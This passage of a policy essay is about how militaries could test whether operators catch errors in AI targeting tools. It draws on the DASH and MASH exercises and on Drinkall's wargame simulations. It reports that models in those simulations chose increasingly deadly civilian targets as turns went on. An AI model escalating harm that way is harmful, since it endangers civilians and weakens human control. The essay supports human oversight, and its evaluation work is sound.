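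The models also chose more harmful types of target as the simulations went on. The average expected number of civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use site rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The rise reflects the choice of targets because Drinkall gave each type of site a fixed number of deaths, such as 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. Examiners could reproduce this with a sequence of scenarios, each slightly worse than the last, and see whether the operator notices that she is approving strikes she would have rejected an hour earlier.

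These rates do not predict how a military system would behave. Half of the 30 actions were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack, and Drinkall had no human players for comparison. Newer models have replaced the three he tested. A force should use his method on the exact version of the software it plans to deploy, with case files whose facts it already knows. Lawyers can then confirm which outputs are wrong, and examiners can plant those outputs in the test word for word, along with any reasons the system gave.

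The records would also show how common each kind of error is. Suppose an operator accepts 10 per cent of wrong labels but 50 per cent of outputs with a missing warning. On a test with equal numbers of both, she would accept 30 per cent of the errors. If four fifths of the system's errors in real use are missing warnings and the rest are wrong labels, she would accept 42 per cent of them on the job.

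Some realistic errors seem unrelated to law at first. In 2025, the US Air Force tested AI tools that matched weapons to targets. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* includes a Space Force general's example of their errors. A tool might choose an infrared-guided weapon that suits the target but ignore the cloud that day. A weapon that can't detect its target may miss and hit something else, so an operator who overlooks the weather could also fail to take a feasible precaution.

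### What recent exercises measured

That example comes from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series held in Las Vegas. It is the best recent source of military measurements of people and AI making the same decisions. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) gives the Air Force's account of the third round, which included American, Canadian and British personnel. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* covers MASH, a larger exercise that linked several tools.

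| Exercise | What the AI tools did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, summer 2025 | Matched weapons to targets | Tools: 10 options in about 8 seconds. Crews: 3 options in about 16 minutes |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Planned courses of action | Best tool: 97% of options viable. People: 48%, in about 19 minutes |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identified objects, matched capabilities to them and planned | One officer: five or six taskings in the time one used to take |

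The 97 and 48 per cent are weaker evidence for deferring to the machine than they look. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems, one hour and constant pressure. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had also reformatted all the briefing data so that its software could read them. The figures therefore compare the best of several tools, using prepared data, with people working outside their normal jobs.

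Even the best tool would regularly show operators a bad option. If 3 per cent of its options are not viable and it offers ten at a time, about one list in four will contain at least one that isn't viable, assuming the failures are unrelated. A test needs to measure how often the crew picks that option. The published accounts don't include this figure, or any information on whether any of the options would have been unlawful. Henley reports that participants' trust in the tools grew during DASH-3, which is good only if they also kept catching the bad options.

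The series could supply the missing evidence with little extra work, because it already has crews, realistic tasks and people who score the results. The Department of War describes DASH-2 as comparing crews with and without AI, and a later round collected data on workload, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. Organisers would have to test participants some weeks beforehand, plant a few errors, record first answers and ask lawyers to score the options. Some of the evidence may already exist, since the Air Force was still analysing the MASH data when DefenseScoop reported on it.

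### Pressure, rank and deception

DASH-3 also shows why a test needs realistic pressure. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the people were often overwhelmed and forgot or misremembered parts of it. An operator may know that an infrared weapon needs a clear view, or that a clinic opens at eight, but forget it when three people are talking to her. Gains from practice can also disappear. University of Colorado Boulder (2021) reports that "the benefits of practice were completely erased" in an experiment with undergraduates in a shooting simulation, and one of the researchers suggested studying training that mirrors the conditions of the test.

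Rank adds a different kind of pressure. A lieutenant who would reject the system's label when alone may accept it once a colonel has told the pilots to stand by. Examiners can test this by having a senior officer endorse the system's output in a random half of the scenarios before the lieutenant answers. If she abandons more correct answers in that half, she is deferring to the senior officer, which a lesson on AI won't correct.

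Examiners should score operators separately on how well they catch deception. The team that invents tricks for training can hold some back for the exercise, so that examiners can compare operators' scores on familiar errors with their scores on new tricks. If the first scores don't predict the second, a pass should count only as evidence that an operator can catch the system's ordinary mistakes.

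Adding each kind of pressure separately, to randomly chosen scenarios, takes longer than adding them all at once, but it shows the force what to change. If performance collapses when all the pressures are combined, the force can't tell whether operators need more time, fewer radios to monitor or better protection from pressure by senior officers.

### How long a pass should last

Little is known about how quickly people lose the ability to catch a system's errors. For skills in general, a 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that after more than a year without practice, the average person performed worse than about 92 per cent of people did right after training. Performance declined more on mental tasks than on physical ones. An operator who returns from a year in an unrelated post should therefore retake the test before she approves anything, even if her certificate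 is still valid.

For everyone else, the force can set the retest interval from its own data. It could retest a random third of its operators after three months, another third after six and the rest after twelve, always with new scenarios. If harmful switches have clearly increased by six months but not by three, a pass should last three months. Airports also retest people when their results get worse. Riz à Porta and colleagues report that under EU rules, screeners at many airports who miss the minimum score on inserted images must retrain and pass another test before resuming work.

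Software updates are harder to schedule around because they can change the system's errors overnight. After each update, testers should run the old case files through the new version and compare the outputs. If only the menus have changed, the old test results probably still apply. But an update could halve total errors while doubling the number of missing warnings. The qualifications of operators who passed mainly by catching wrong labels would then be out of date, even though the system had improved. If updates come monthly, retesting everyone each time would be impractical, but a dozen operators could take a short test on whatever has changed, and the rest would take it only if that group did badly.

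### When the procedure allows only seconds

One can object that the money for this work would do more good if it paid for more reviewers, current imagery and a second reader. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). With 43 seconds per target, even the best analyst will approve a school along with every other target. Her certificate will then only make the procedure look safer than it is, and it may help her superiors blame her afterwards. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* offers some support for the objection, since it found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

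This objection holds for any test that gives people ten minutes when their job gives them 43 seconds, but it is much weaker against a test at the job's own pace. Suppose the same operators catch 90 per cent of seeded errors with ten minutes per target, 70 per cent with three minutes and 15 per cent with 43 seconds. They clearly know the law and can read the evidence, so more training would be pointless. The force would have measured how many more errors its operators miss because of its own timetable, which it could not have learned from an argument about procedure alone.

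A certificate could then state the fastest pace at which the operator met the standard. If that was five minutes per target, she could approve at most 12 an hour, and a commander who wanted 50 would have to add operators or accept fewer targets. The limit would need rechecking whenever new tools speed up the work. The officer quoted about MASH said one tasking used to take his team 50 minutes to an hour. Completing five or six in the same time leaves about ten minutes for each, and nobody has reported how well crews catch errors at that speed.

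The reply depends on commanders obeying the limit on the first day of a war, when they will most want to ignore it. It also doesn't help a missile-defence crew, who can't delay an incoming missile. If no crew can catch errors in the time available, testing each member will not make the crew safer. The force has to decide in advance instead when the system may fire and when it must stay switched off.
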